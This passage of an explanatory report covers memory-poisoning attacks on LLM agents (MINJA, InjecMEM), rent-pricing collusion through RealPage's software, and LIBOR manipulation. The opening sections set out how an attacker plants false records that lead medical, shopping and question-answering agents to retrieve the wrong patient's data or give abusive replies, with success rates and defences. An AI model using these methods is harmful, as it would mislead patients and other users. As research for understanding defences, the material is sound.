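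2. He repeats the questions with a little less of the explanation each time. The agent finds its own earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it needs less and less prompting.
3. Eventually he asks an ordinary question with no explanation, and the agent still looks up patient B. The saved record now pairs a normal-looking question with a wrong procedure.

When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent is likely to retrieve this record because the doctor's question looks so similar.

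Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. For each setting they chose nine pairs, such as two patients or two products. They mixed 10 or 15 attack requests per pair with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked new questions about the victim in each pair. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the wrong reasoning in response to the attacker's request, and the whole attack as successful if the agent repeated that reasoning for someone else.

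| Agent and task | Successful injections (%) | Later questions misdirected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapped patients (GPT-4) | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Medical records, swapped medicines (GPT-4) | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Shopping, swapped products (GPT-4) | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Shopping, swapped products (GPT-4o) | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| General knowledge, wrong answers (GPT-4 and GPT-4o) | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Average | 98.2 | 76.8 |

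A paying client has the clearest motive to attack the shopping agent, because a seller could send people who want a rival's product to his own. The agent saved only purchases that satisfied the user, which is little protection when the user is the attacker. In the medical and shopping tests, accuracy on other questions fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, so most users would have noticed nothing. It fell by 10 points in the general-knowledge tests.

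Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to screen requests for attacks. When they told it exactly which trick to look for, it caught 261 of 270 attacks on the medical agents but none on the shopping or general-knowledge agents. When they gave it a general warning about risky requests, it caught 53 of 135 attacks on the shopping agent. But with the same warning, it flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on one of the medical datasets.

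### Honest records can crowd out false ones

Dong and colleagues measured MINJA's success rates on agents whose memories held few harmless records about the victim. The medical agent started with four harmless records and the other agents with none, and the harmless requests they mixed in were about other things. Even these requests sometimes weakened the attack. When their number rose from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapped patients fell from 69 to 31 percent, but it stayed above 80 percent for swapped medicines and products.

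In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how honest records in an agent's memory affect an attack. With an empty memory, the attack misdirected GPT-4o-mini 62 percent of the time and a small Llama model 53 percent of the time. When they stored six honest records, only two of which concerned the patient under attack, the success rates fell to 6.67 percent and zero, respectively.

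Honest records helped the two models resist the attack in different ways. For GPT-4o-mini, they mostly kept false records out of the three that the agent retrieved. The Llama model still accepted almost all the attacker's false instructions, but it followed the honest records when someone asked a normal question.

This is encouraging, but the test was small. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, and their attacker sent only two poisoned requests, compared with 15 in Dong and colleagues' medical tests. Sending four made no significant difference. They also searched the memory by counting how many characters differed between two requests, whereas many agents search by meaning. Counting characters favoured honest records because the false ones contained an extra patient number.

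*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested several memory systems after filling them with long histories of ordinary conversation. Poisoning still worked but had less effect, because the false records had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. Existing records therefore give some protection on subjects that many people ask about, but much less for a patient with no earlier records or a product that nobody has yet bought through the agent.

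### One message instead of fifteen

MINJA needs a series of requests about one name. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to influence an agent's answers on a whole topic, such as health, with a single message. The first part of the message contains many common health terms, so that the agent will retrieve the record for a wide range of health questions. The second part is a short string of text, found by a computer search, that makes the language model give a fixed response whenever it reads the record. In the tests, that response was an abusive refusal to answer.

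In MemoryOS, the main memory system tested, the agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5 percent of questions on the topic. When it did, it gave the planned response 76.6 percent of the time. The overall success rate was therefore 35.6 percent (0.465 × 0.766). On MemGPT, another memory system, it was 18.1 percent.

The agent also retrieved the record less often as the topic's history grew. On average, it retrieved the record for 61 percent of first questions after the attack, but for only 35 percent of the first 50 questions. Ordinary filters for malicious text lowered the overall success rate only to between 27 and 30 percent. A stricter filter that rejected unusual text stopped the attack completely but also blocked 72 percent of harmless records.

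InjecMEM demands more technical skill than MINJA. Tian and colleagues needed access to the language model's weights to find the right string, and a customer of a closed model doesn't have that access. A string they found using a 7-billion-weight Qwen model didn't work at all on the 3- and 14-billion versions. When they searched using two Qwen models together, the resulting string, once retrieved, worked 37 percent of the time on the 3-billion version and 64 percent on the 14-billion version. An attacker might therefore be able to find a working string using a related open model, but a string developed on Qwen and Mistral models failed completely on Llama.

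### Do these attacks need a shared memory?

Dong and colleagues state that MINJA assumes all users share one memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker's false records would mislead only the attacker. The researchers add that the attacker could still take over a victim's account, but he would then be an intruder rather than an ordinary client.

Like MINJA, InjecMEM needs a shared memory for one client to affect another, though Tian and colleagues don't state this assumption. They require only that the agent saves its interactions and searches them when it gets a new request. But in their main scenario, the attacker's message later causes the agent to give other users bad answers, which can happen only if the agent searches the same memory for all of them.

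Giving each user a separate memory wouldn't prevent every attack, because an attacker could also poison a victim's private memory. He could put the poisoned text in an email or another source that the victim's agent reads through a compromised tool. The agent may then save the text in its memory, where it remains even after someone repairs the tool. The attacker would have to reach each victim individually, but he wouldn't need to be a client of the service.

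### Separating memories and what it costs

The direct remedy is to give each user a separate memory and let the agent search only that one. Dong and colleagues recommend this along with strong checks on users' identities. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which private information leaked from one user to another. Either dividing the memory or checking who owned each record stopped the leak. These tests were about leaks, but a planted record would have to cross the same boundary to reach another user.

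Separation also prevents accidents. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how information that is correct for one team member can silently make an agent's results worse for another.

The drawback is that users can no longer benefit from each other's experience. Hu, Zhao and colleagues measured this benefit in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) using ShareMem, a system that gives each agent its own memory plus a common pool of useful procedures. On web tasks, sharing raised the share of steps that agents completed correctly by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the language model. For example, DeepSeek v4-flash improved from 44.2 to 48.0 percent. On coding tasks, the gains were smaller for most models, ranging from 0.16 to 2.91 points.

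These web tests favoured sharing, because no user had any previous experience of the websites in his own tasks. With one model, Hu and colleagues varied how often users did have such experience:

| Tasks for which the user had experience of the same website | Gain from sharing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 49.6% | 1.30 |
| 98.8% | −0.13 |

With separate memories, an established user would therefore lose very little. New users would lose more, and so would hospital staff who each see only a few of the hospital's cases.

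ShareMem shares general procedures among users, such as how to book a delivery, but keeps each person's preferences private and looks them up only for that person. Hu and colleagues also tried letting agents see other users' preferences, labeled with whose they were, and told the agents not to apply them. Agents sometimes applied them anyway, and average performance was worse than with ShareMem for every model on both sets of tasks that involved preferences.

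This arrangement would make it harder to plant a false fact about one person, but a false procedure could still spread through the common pool. When Hu and colleagues built the memories from agents' own imperfect attempts instead of human demonstrations, ShareMem's success rate fell by 5.9 points. That was more than the 4.1 points that sharing had added in the same setting. The agents' mistakes were accidental, whereas a client could deliberately plant the most harmful procedures.

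## What happens when competing firms feed one pricing model?

When competing firms feed true data into one pricing model, its recommendations can help all of them charge more. A single firm might also gain by sending false data that leads the model to recommend higher prices to the firm's rivals. These two problems are easy to confuse but need different remedies. The American lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, are about pooling true data.

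### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, estimates that it controls at least 80 percent of the US market for commercial rent-setting software. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints their complaint with a proposed settlement. The complaint is one side's accusation, but it describes the software in detail and often quotes RealPage's own documents and staff.

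The complaint is mainly about two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM). Landlords who used them gave RealPage updated data on each apartment every night, including the rent after discounts, the lease length, and how many people had visited the building or applied to live there. RealPage also collected data from landlords who used only its other products, such as its property management software. It had data on more than 16 million apartments, although AIRM and YieldStar set prices for only about 3 million.

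Rivals' private data entered AIRM both when RealPage trained it and when it calculated rents. Three or four times a year, RealPage retrained the models on millions of leases and applications. The resulting numbers, which describe how supply and demand behave, were then used for every AIRM client in the country. Every night, the software also used rivals' data to recommend a rent for each floor plan, such as the one-bedroom apartments in a building:

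1. It chose a group of peers, usually nearby buildings with similar floor plans and rents.
2. It worked out a market range from the rents in the peers' signed leases. It never recommended a rent below the bottom of this range, but it could go above the top.
3. It compared the building's actual leasing with a forecast and recommended a new rent if the two didn't match.
4. If the building was on track but its peers' rents had risen, it recommended an increase anyway, to keep the building's place in the range.
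5. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, and used this to decide how far the rent should move.

The software then set a price for each apartment. If many leases were due to end in the same month, the landlord would have to fill many apartments at once, which tends to push rents down. The software therefore set higher rents for new leases that would end in those months. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, it also accounted for when rivals' leases would end. The software made this adjustment after the landlord had accepted or rejected the recommended rent, so rivals' data could affect a landlord's rents even if the landlord rejected every recommendation.

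One building has almost no influence on a model trained on millions of leases, but it can matter a lot in a small group of peers. According to the complaint, five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the apartments in each of 595 zip codes with at least 1,000 apartments. A large landlord in one of these zip codes could strongly influence the rents recommended to its neighbours.

### Were landlords free to say no?

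Each morning, a building's manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or set a different one. According to the complaint, RealPage made accepting much easier than refusing. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to write a business reason for each one she refused. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

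The software could also accept recommendations automatically. By default it did so for changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, though landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with limits of zero, so that it accepted nothing. The adviser then only had to persuade them to raise the limits.

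One defence is that landlords could decline the recommendations, and often did. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1 percent of it. By this measure, landlords accepted only 40 to 50 percent of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. According to the complaint, though, nearly 60 percent of final rents were within 2.5 percent of the recommendation, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

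Neither set of figures shows how much the software influenced rents. The advice may still have influenced a manager who rejects a 5 percent increase but raises the rent by 3 percent. An experienced manager might also have come within 5 percent of the software's recommendation without seeing it. A better test would compare these rents with what the same landlords would have charged without the software.

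RealPage says its data have historically pushed rents lower (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ*, 2025). That is possible in principle, because a landlord who doesn't realise that demand has fallen may ask too much and have empty apartments, and better data could lead him to cut the rent. But the complaint describes features that worked against such cuts, including the minimum below which the software wouldn't go. In 2023, AIRM still recommended increases for one building that had too many vacancies and whose peers were cutting rents. A RealPage executive explained that the model would recommend the highest price it could without affecting demand.

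### Higher rents from true data

Lawyers call it *hub-and-spoke* collusion when competitors coordinate through a shared partner instead of directly. The complaint accuses each landlord of agreeing with RealPage to share private data and to use the software in a way that aligned prices. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

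An invented example shows why this could pay. Landlords A and B own similar buildings in the same neighbourhood. To keep things simple, they have no costs, and the number of apartments A can let is

120 − 0.08 × (A's rent) + 0.04 × (B's rent).

The same formula applies to B with the rents swapped. If A raises its rent by $100, it loses eight tenants, and four of them move to B. When the landlords compete, each charges $1,000, rents out 80 apartments and earns $80,000 a month. Neither can earn more by changing only its own rent.

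If both charged $1,500, each would let only 60 apartments but earn $90,000. But each would be tempted to undercut the other. If B stayed at $1,500, A could cut its rent to $1,125, let 90 apartments and earn $101,250, while B's income would fall to $67,500. To keep rents at $1,500, the landlords need some way to prevent undercutting.

Software that follows rivals' rents can reduce the temptation. Suppose B accepts recommendations that move its rent by 50 cents for every dollar that A changes its own. A's best rent is then about $1,167, which raises B's to about $1,083. A earns $81,667 and B earns $86,667. If B's software matched A's rent dollar for dollar, A would do best by charging $1,500. A submits only true data and may never speak to B, but it has a reason to raise its rent because it knows that B's software will raise B's rent in response.

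This would be strategic input without misreporting, because A really does charge the higher rent, but partly for its effect on B. The complaint describes a landlord who raised rents by more than 25 percent within eleven months of adopting YieldStar. The landlord told RealPage that it had also "brought the rest of the Comps rents up with us", meaning the rents of comparable buildings. We can't tell from one landlord's account how much of that increase came from the software, since rents may have been rising anyway.

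The complaint also describes landlords coordinating directly, at monthly RealPage meetings where competing users discussed rent increases and discounts. At one in May 2021, a Willow Bridge representative asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation? :)" Such conversations make it harder to tell how much of the effect on rents came from the shared model alone. They matter legally because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, bans agreements that restrain trade. A landlord who sees a rival's advertised rent and decides alone to match it has made no such agreement.

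### Higher rents from a false report

Now suppose the software only estimates demand from A's and B's data and recommends the rent that each would charge in ordinary competition, without helping them act together. With true data it recommends $1,000. Landlord A could invent applications and leases to make demand look 10 percent higher. The software would then estimate the first number in the formula as 132 instead of 120 and recommend $1,100 to both.

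B follows this advice and charges $1,100. A knows the advice is wrong and charges $1,025, its best rent given B's. The table compares this outcome with honest competition, a bigger lie and open cooperation.

| Situation | A's rent | B's rent | A's monthly income | B's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data, ordinary competition | $1,000 | $1,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| A makes demand look 10% higher | $1,025 | $1,100 | $84,050 | $80,300 |
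| A makes demand look 25% higher | $1,062.50 | $1,250 | $90,313 | $78,125 |
| Honest data, both charge the best joint rent | $1,500 | $1,500 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

A gains because some of B's tenants move to A when B's rent rises. B also gains slightly from the smaller lie, because its higher rent leads A to charge more too. B starts to lose only if A exaggerates demand by more than about 14 percent. B might therefore not complain about a modest lie, while tenants in both buildings pay more.

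The lie would be hard to keep up. After the 10 percent exaggeration, the software forecasts that B will let 88 apartments at the recommended rents, but B lets only 73. A system like RealPage's compares actual leasing with its forecast, so it might soon recommend a lower rent for B. A would also have to hide that it charges $1,025, because its real leases would contradict the claim of high demand if they reached the system.

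But the lie may only need to work briefly, like Timothy Connor's false reports on Waze. A landlord could exaggerate demand just before a rival sends tenants their renewal offers. Even if the rival's own data later correct the estimate, some tenants will already have signed for a year at the higher rent.

### Why rivals can't simply trust each other

In the example, A benefits when B charges more, whether demand is high or low, so A wants to report high demand either way. If B understands this and can't check A's report, B has no reason to believe it, even when it is true. This is the *truth-telling problem* in oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Amir Ziv examined it in a 1993 paper on information sharing.

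The most profitable lie depends on how the firms compete. Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, choose how much to produce, and the price is 120 minus their total output. Each has costs of 30 per unit. If both know this, each produces 30 units and earns 900. If A convinces B that A's costs are only 15 per unit, B expects A to produce 40 units and cuts its output to 25. A then does best by producing 32.5 units and earns 1,056, while B earns 812.5.

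A manufacturer that competes on quantity wants to appear to have low costs, because its rival will then produce less. A landlord that competes on price wants to appear to have high costs, because its rival will then expect high rents and feel safe charging more. In both cases, firms that only exchange messages have a reason to distort them.

RealPage's main products largely avoided this problem because they took data directly from the software that landlords used to collect rent, manage leases and do their accounts. To submit false data, a landlord would have had to falsify the records it used to run its own business. One landlord told the owners of its buildings that YieldStar's recommendations used "100% truth" about competitors' activity.

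The remedies for lying and for price-fixing therefore conflict. Checking the data protects landlords from each other's lies but also makes the shared data more useful for coordinating rents. Data that landlords don't trust is less useful for both honest forecasting and collusion. An operator that rewards or enforces honest reporting still has to consider how clients will use the model's answers.

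### Where false data could have got in

RealPage also collected less reliable data by making more than 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords to ask about rents, discounts and occupancy. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage's software used such survey data until September 2024 to place a building in its market range. A landlord who exaggerated its rents on the phone might have raised the rents that the software recommended to its neighbours, without changing any of its own records.

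Landlords could also manipulate an older RealPage product, Lease Rent Options (LRO). Its users entered data about their competitors by hand each week, which they took from public websites or got by asking the competitors directly. A landlord who typed in a false number would mainly distort its own rent recommendations, but one who gave a competitor a false number over the phone could affect the competitor's.

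Landlords cared about the accuracy of such information. At an industry event in February 2020, representatives of three landlords shared advice on collecting it and called good relationships with competitors "critical" for getting accurate data. Regular contact could discourage lying, because a landlord caught giving false numbers might get none in return, but it could also make price fixing easier.

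Landlords could have lied in these ways, but the lawsuits accuse them of sharing true information, and the theory of harm depends on the data being good enough to guide rents. The lawsuits are therefore strong evidence that competitors will feed private data into a shared pricing model, but not that they will falsify that data.

The complaint describes RealPage itself changing an input to get higher recommendations. A client asked why the software compared its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant buildings, the client's would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases. Clients could also ask RealPage to add or remove comparison buildings. A landlord could therefore influence its own recommended rent by choosing its comparisons, even if every lease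 in the system was genuine.

### What the federal settlement changes

RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. It treats rivals' data differently depending on how the software uses them:

- **Calculating rents.** RealPage generally can't use private data from buildings with other owners. It can still use public information, such as advertised rents.
- **Training models.** RealPage can use other owners' private data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its three existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new models trained on such data can't distinguish any areas within the country.
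- **Surveys.** RealPage can't carry out new market surveys for its pricing products, although it can make limited use of data collected before 30 September 2024.

There is also an exception for a building with less than two years of its own data. If its owner has no comparable building, RealPage can fill the gap with another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. It can't use the same data for competing owners in one area.

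The settlement also bars RealPage from pressuring or paying landlords to accept recommendations, and landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance. Limits on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases. The software must allow recommendations below the market range to the same extent as recommendations above it. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, which the Justice Department can extend by up to 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years unless the Department ends it early.

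The settlement was written to stop landlords from coordinating rents, but it would also make lying less useful. A false lease in one building could no longer affect the next morning's recommendation for a competitor across the street. At most, it could enter a model a year later, among data from a whole state or country. However, a landlord could still advertise a high rent and quietly offer discounts to people who apply. Software that relied on advertised rents would then overestimate what tenants pay.

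RealPage must follow these terms while it waits for the court's approval. *DOJ Stands Firm on RealPage Antitrust Settlement Amidst Public Scrutiny Over Rental* (Learn Laws, May 2026) reported that the Justice Department had answered eight public comments and planned to ask the court to approve the settlement. The department's later proposed judgment for Willow Bridge refers to the RealPage judgment as already "entered". That suggests that the court has approved it, but the wording may only anticipate approval. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman said the settlement would "bless" the legality of the company's products, according to The Real Deal.

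Some landlords have accepted stricter limits than RealPage has. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments, many of them for owners who compete with each other. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that under Willow Bridge's proposed settlement of July 2026, the company can't combine different owners' pricing data, even when all the owners are its clients. It also can't use an outside product trained on other landlords' data. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge has approved the Justice Department's settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments.

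### Renters, states and new laws

In late 2022, renters began their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. In October 2025, 27 landlords and property managers began settling for an estimated $141 million, and the total later grew to nearly $360 million. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee had approved the settlements as fair, according to a filing of 15 October 2026.

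Nine states are still suing RealPage alongside the federal case. RealPage argued that its settlement with the Justice Department had made their claims pointless, which the states disputed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The court refused to throw out the case, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon on 2 October in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move*. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the states' accusations are true.

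The states want the court to stop RealPage and landlords from sharing private information and working together to raise rents (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). They have also settled with individual landlords. In June 2026, a judge approved a $7 million deal between the nine states and LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment company Blackstone (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

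The renters' settlements limit what some other governments can recover. A federal judge ruled that the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington state can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. But they can't bring claims on behalf of their residents, because the private settlements already cover those claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. A judge has also cancelled the 29 March 2027 date for Washington, D.C.'s jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

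New York went further and passed a law against landlords using such software to set rents. RealPage challenged it as a restriction on free speech, and a federal judge temporarily blocked part of it, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge found the company only "marginally" likely to win its free speech argument. New York has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

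## What did LIBOR show about members who profit from a shared number?

LIBOR showed that firms will skew their reports to a shared system for years if they profit from its output, even when the system ignores extreme reports. The London Inter-bank Offered Rate was a daily estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. It was a simple average rather than a learned model, but the banks that supplied the numbers also held contracts whose value depended on the result. Regulators found that banks had submitted false data, whereas the RealPage lawsuits concern firms that pooled true data.

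The British Bankers' Association, a trade group, ran LIBOR. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) describes how it worked at the time of the scandal. For major currencies such as the US dollar, 16 banks each reported the rate at which they thought they could borrow just before 11 a.m. The association's agent, Thomson Reuters, dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and published the mean of the other eight. It published rates for ten currencies and for loans lasting from one night to a year.

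Contracts worth well over $300 trillion used LIBOR. Many were *interest rate swaps*, in which one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR on it. The sum never changes hands. If LIBOR falls, the side that pays it saves money at the other side's expense.

### How far could one bank move the rate?

Suppose 16 banks report the following rates. The bank reporting 2.50 percent would profit from a lower LIBOR, so it reports 2.30 percent instead.

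| | Lowest four (dropped) | Middle eight (averaged) | Highest four (dropped) | LIBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 2.39, 2.40, 2.41, 2.42 | 2.44, 2.45, 2.46, 2.47, 2.47, 2.48, 2.49, 2.50 | 2.51, 2.52, 2.53, 2.55 | 2.47 |
| One false report | 2.30, 2.39, 2.40, 2.41 | 2.42, 2.44, 2.45, 2.46, 2.47, 2.47, 2.48, 2.49 | 2.51, 2.52, 2.53, 2.55 | 2.46 |

The rule drops the false report, but the lie still works because it pushes another bank's 2.42 into the middle group in place of the 2.50. The average falls by 0.08/8 = 0.01 percentage points, which traders call one *basis point*. If the bank pays three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, it saves

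$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000.

Trimming limits the damage, because the bank gains no more by reporting zero than by reporting 2.42. Under a plain mean of all 16 reports, a report of zero would have lowered LIBOR by 15.6 basis points and saved the bank $3.9 million. The median would have been safer than the trimmed mean, since the same lie would have moved it by only half a basis point, worth $125,000. But submitting a false report is free, so even $125,000 is a good reason to lie. Trimmed means in federated learning also limit the gain from lying without eliminating it.

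Trimming is less effective when banks work together. If the bank at 2.49 also moves its report to the bottom, 2.41 enters the middle group too and LIBOR falls by two basis points. Five banks can defeat the rule completely, because it drops only the four lowest reports and the fifth counts in full.

One real case involved a much smaller change. In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told a colleague in London by email that they would prefer a higher one-month dollar rate. They were due to receive LIBOR on about $15 billion. The colleague had expected to submit 4.29 percent but submitted 4.295. The other seven reports in the middle group were all 4.29, so LIBOR came out at 4.29063 instead of 4.29. On $15 billion for one month, the difference was worth only about $7,800.

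### What regulators found

The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, documented the practice at the Swiss bank UBS. Its *Final Notice* (2012) records more than 800 requests from UBS traders to colleagues between 2005 and 2010 to adjust the bank's yen LIBOR reports. One manager replied to a request with "standing order, sir". UBS also routinely rounded its Swiss franc reports by a quarter to half a basis point in whichever direction suited its trades.

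UBS traders also tried to influence other banks' reports. One trader made more than 80 documented requests to people at four other banks, and offered trades that would let both sides profit from the same movement in the rate. Traders sent over 1,000 requests to brokers, who arranged deals between banks and often advised the banks on what to report. UBS rewarded some brokers with *wash trades*, pairs of trades that cancelled each other out and served only to generate fees. In one campaign, a trader planned to lower UBS's own reports in "small drops" to avoid suspicion.

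Five internal audits missed all this, although at least 70 other employees could read some of the requests in group chats and emails. Until 2009, the people who submitted UBS's rates also traded contracts that depended on them. UBS then separated the two jobs, but traders kept making requests and disguised them as "market colour", or ordinary market news.

Banks also had a second motive to misreport during the financial crisis, because a bank that reported a high borrowing cost might look as if it was in trouble. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, found that Barclays had skewed reports to help its traders and had made false ones on senior managers' orders to protect its reputation (CFTC (2012)). *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, by Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017), cites an estimate that manipulation lowered LIBOR by eight basis points between 2007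 and 2009. It also cites a study that found reports bunched near the edges of the middle group, which is where a bank trying to move the rate would stop, because it would gain nothing by going further.

The CFTC (2015) lists its penalties for manipulating LIBOR and similar interest rates:

| Firm | Date | Penalty ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | April 2015 | 800 |
| UBS | December 2012 | 700 |
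| Rabobank | October 2013 | 475 |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | February 2013 | 325 |
| Barclays | June 2012 | 200 |
| Lloyds | July 2014 | 105 |
| ICAP (broker) | September 2013 | 65 |
| RP Martin (broker) | May 2014 | 1.2 |

The FSA also fined UBS £160 million, and in April 2015 American and British authorities imposed penalties totaling about $2.5 billion on Deutsche Bank. By early 2017, fines worldwide had passed $9 billion, according to Coulter and colleagues.

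### Were the reports false?

Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, received a 14-year prison sentence in 2015, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for the euro. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025.

A bank's borrowing rate was partly a matter of opinion. Different lenders might offer different rates, and on some days nobody was offering a loan of the right kind, so the person submitting the rate often had a range of reasonable figures to choose from. Hayes admitted asking submitters to choose figures in that range to help his trades, but denied asking for any they didn't believe.

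In this report's terms, Hayes admitted to strategic input but denied misreporting. The difference may matter little to the other side of the trade. If the bank in the example could honestly have submitted anything from 2.46 to 2.50, submitting 2.46 would have lowered LIBOR by half a basis point and saved the bank $125,000.

The trial judge had told the jury that a report couldn't be honest if the submitter took any account of the bank's trading interests. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong, because the jury had to decide for itself whether the submitter really held the stated opinion. The jury could treat a trading motive as evidence of dishonesty, but the law didn't require it to.

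The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted either Hayes or Palombo. It did not find them innocent, and it did not rule on the regulators' penalties against banks.

On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders and submitters, as the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) reports. Two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*). British courts have now overturned all seven convictions that followed a trial and one of the two that followed a guilty plea. In the United States, an appeals court had already reversed Connolly's conviction in 2022.

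In 2012, Britain made it a specific crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. But prosecutors still have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is hard when the statement is an opinion.

### Using real loans instead of opinions

A benchmark can avoid this problem by using the rates at which banks actually borrow. A bank that wants to raise the average then has to overpay for a loan. Duffie and Stein (2015), in *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks*, recommend this approach but warn that it isn't enough if the loan market is small.

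Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a trader borrows an amount q at a rate d above the market rate, and the benchmark is the average rate on total borrowing of V, weighted by the size of each loan. The trader pays q × d in extra interest and raises the benchmark by d × q/V. If he also receives the benchmark rate on a position of size P for the same period, then

gain/cost = (P × d × q/V)/(q × d) = P/V.

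The size of the loan and the size of the distortion both cancel out, so manipulation is profitable whenever the trader's position is larger than the whole loan market, ignoring the risk of punishment. With a $10 billion position, he gains ten times what he spends if the market has $1 billion of loans, but gets back only a tenth if it has $100 billion.

Duffie and Stein's figures suggest that the market behind LIBOR was far too small to support the about $100 trillion in swaps that depended on the three-month rate. In data covering a little under half of that market, banks took out only 25 to 30 three-month dollar loans on a typical day, worth about $1 billion, and between three and eight on the quietest days. Duffie and Stein therefore wanted most derivatives to use nearly risk-free rates from much larger markets.

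Regulators moved toward rates based on real transactions. Britain chose SONIA, a rate based on overnight borrowing, to replace sterling LIBOR. All versions of LIBOR ended in 2024, although EURIBOR continues, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025). But real transactions can still be manipulated. Coulter and colleagues point to traders who timed their deals to influence gold prices, and to a 60-second window used to set exchange rates.

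### Why count loans by size?

A benchmark based on transactions also needs a rule for how much each transaction counts. Suppose four honest borrowers each take a $100 million loan at 2.50 percent, and a manipulator takes a fifth loan of the same size at 2.40 percent. The average is 2.48 percent. If every loan counts equally regardless of size, the manipulator can split his loan into ten loans of $10 million each and pull the average down to 2.43 percent without borrowing any more money.

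The *volume-weighted average price* prevents this by weighting each transaction by its size. The ten small loans together then count as much as the large one, and the average stays at 2.48. If large loans got even slightly less weight in proportion to their size, splitting one would still increase its total weight.

*Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) provides a theoretical basis for this method. The 2014 version considers benchmarks that are weighted averages of transaction prices and are correct on average. If the administrator can't detect or deter trade splitting, the volume-weighted average is the most accurate of these. The 2021 version also identifies the only weighted average that resists one form of collusion among traders. Volume weighting makes splitting pointless, but a trader can still move the average with one large, badly priced trade.

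### Fining suspicious loans

Duffie and Dworczak's administrator can't impose fines. Coulter and colleagues propose a system that can, and that also asks banks for their opinions in a way that makes honesty pay:

1. The administrator calculates the benchmark from banks' actual loans.
2. It then asks every bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend to each of the others.
3. For each borrower, it draws a rate at random. If any banks have said they would lend at that rate or less, one of them must make the loan at the random rate.
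4. It uses the answers, and possibly other banks' loans, to calculate a *comparison rate* for each bank. This leaves out everything that the bank itself supplied.
5. It fines each bank according to the square of the gap between its own loan rates and the comparison rate.

Suppose a bank is willing to lend at 2.50 percent or more. If it says 2.60 and the random rate is 2.55, it misses a profitable loan. If it says 2.40 and the random rate is 2.45, it may have to lend at a loss. It therefore does best by saying 2.50. The administrator itself borrows the money, and repays it only if the named bank would have repaid a similar loan. The banks' answers don't affect the benchmark.

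The fines reduce manipulation without ending it. In Coulter and colleagues' model, a bank with an exposure of R to the benchmark shifts its loan rates by

R/(m(δ + a)),

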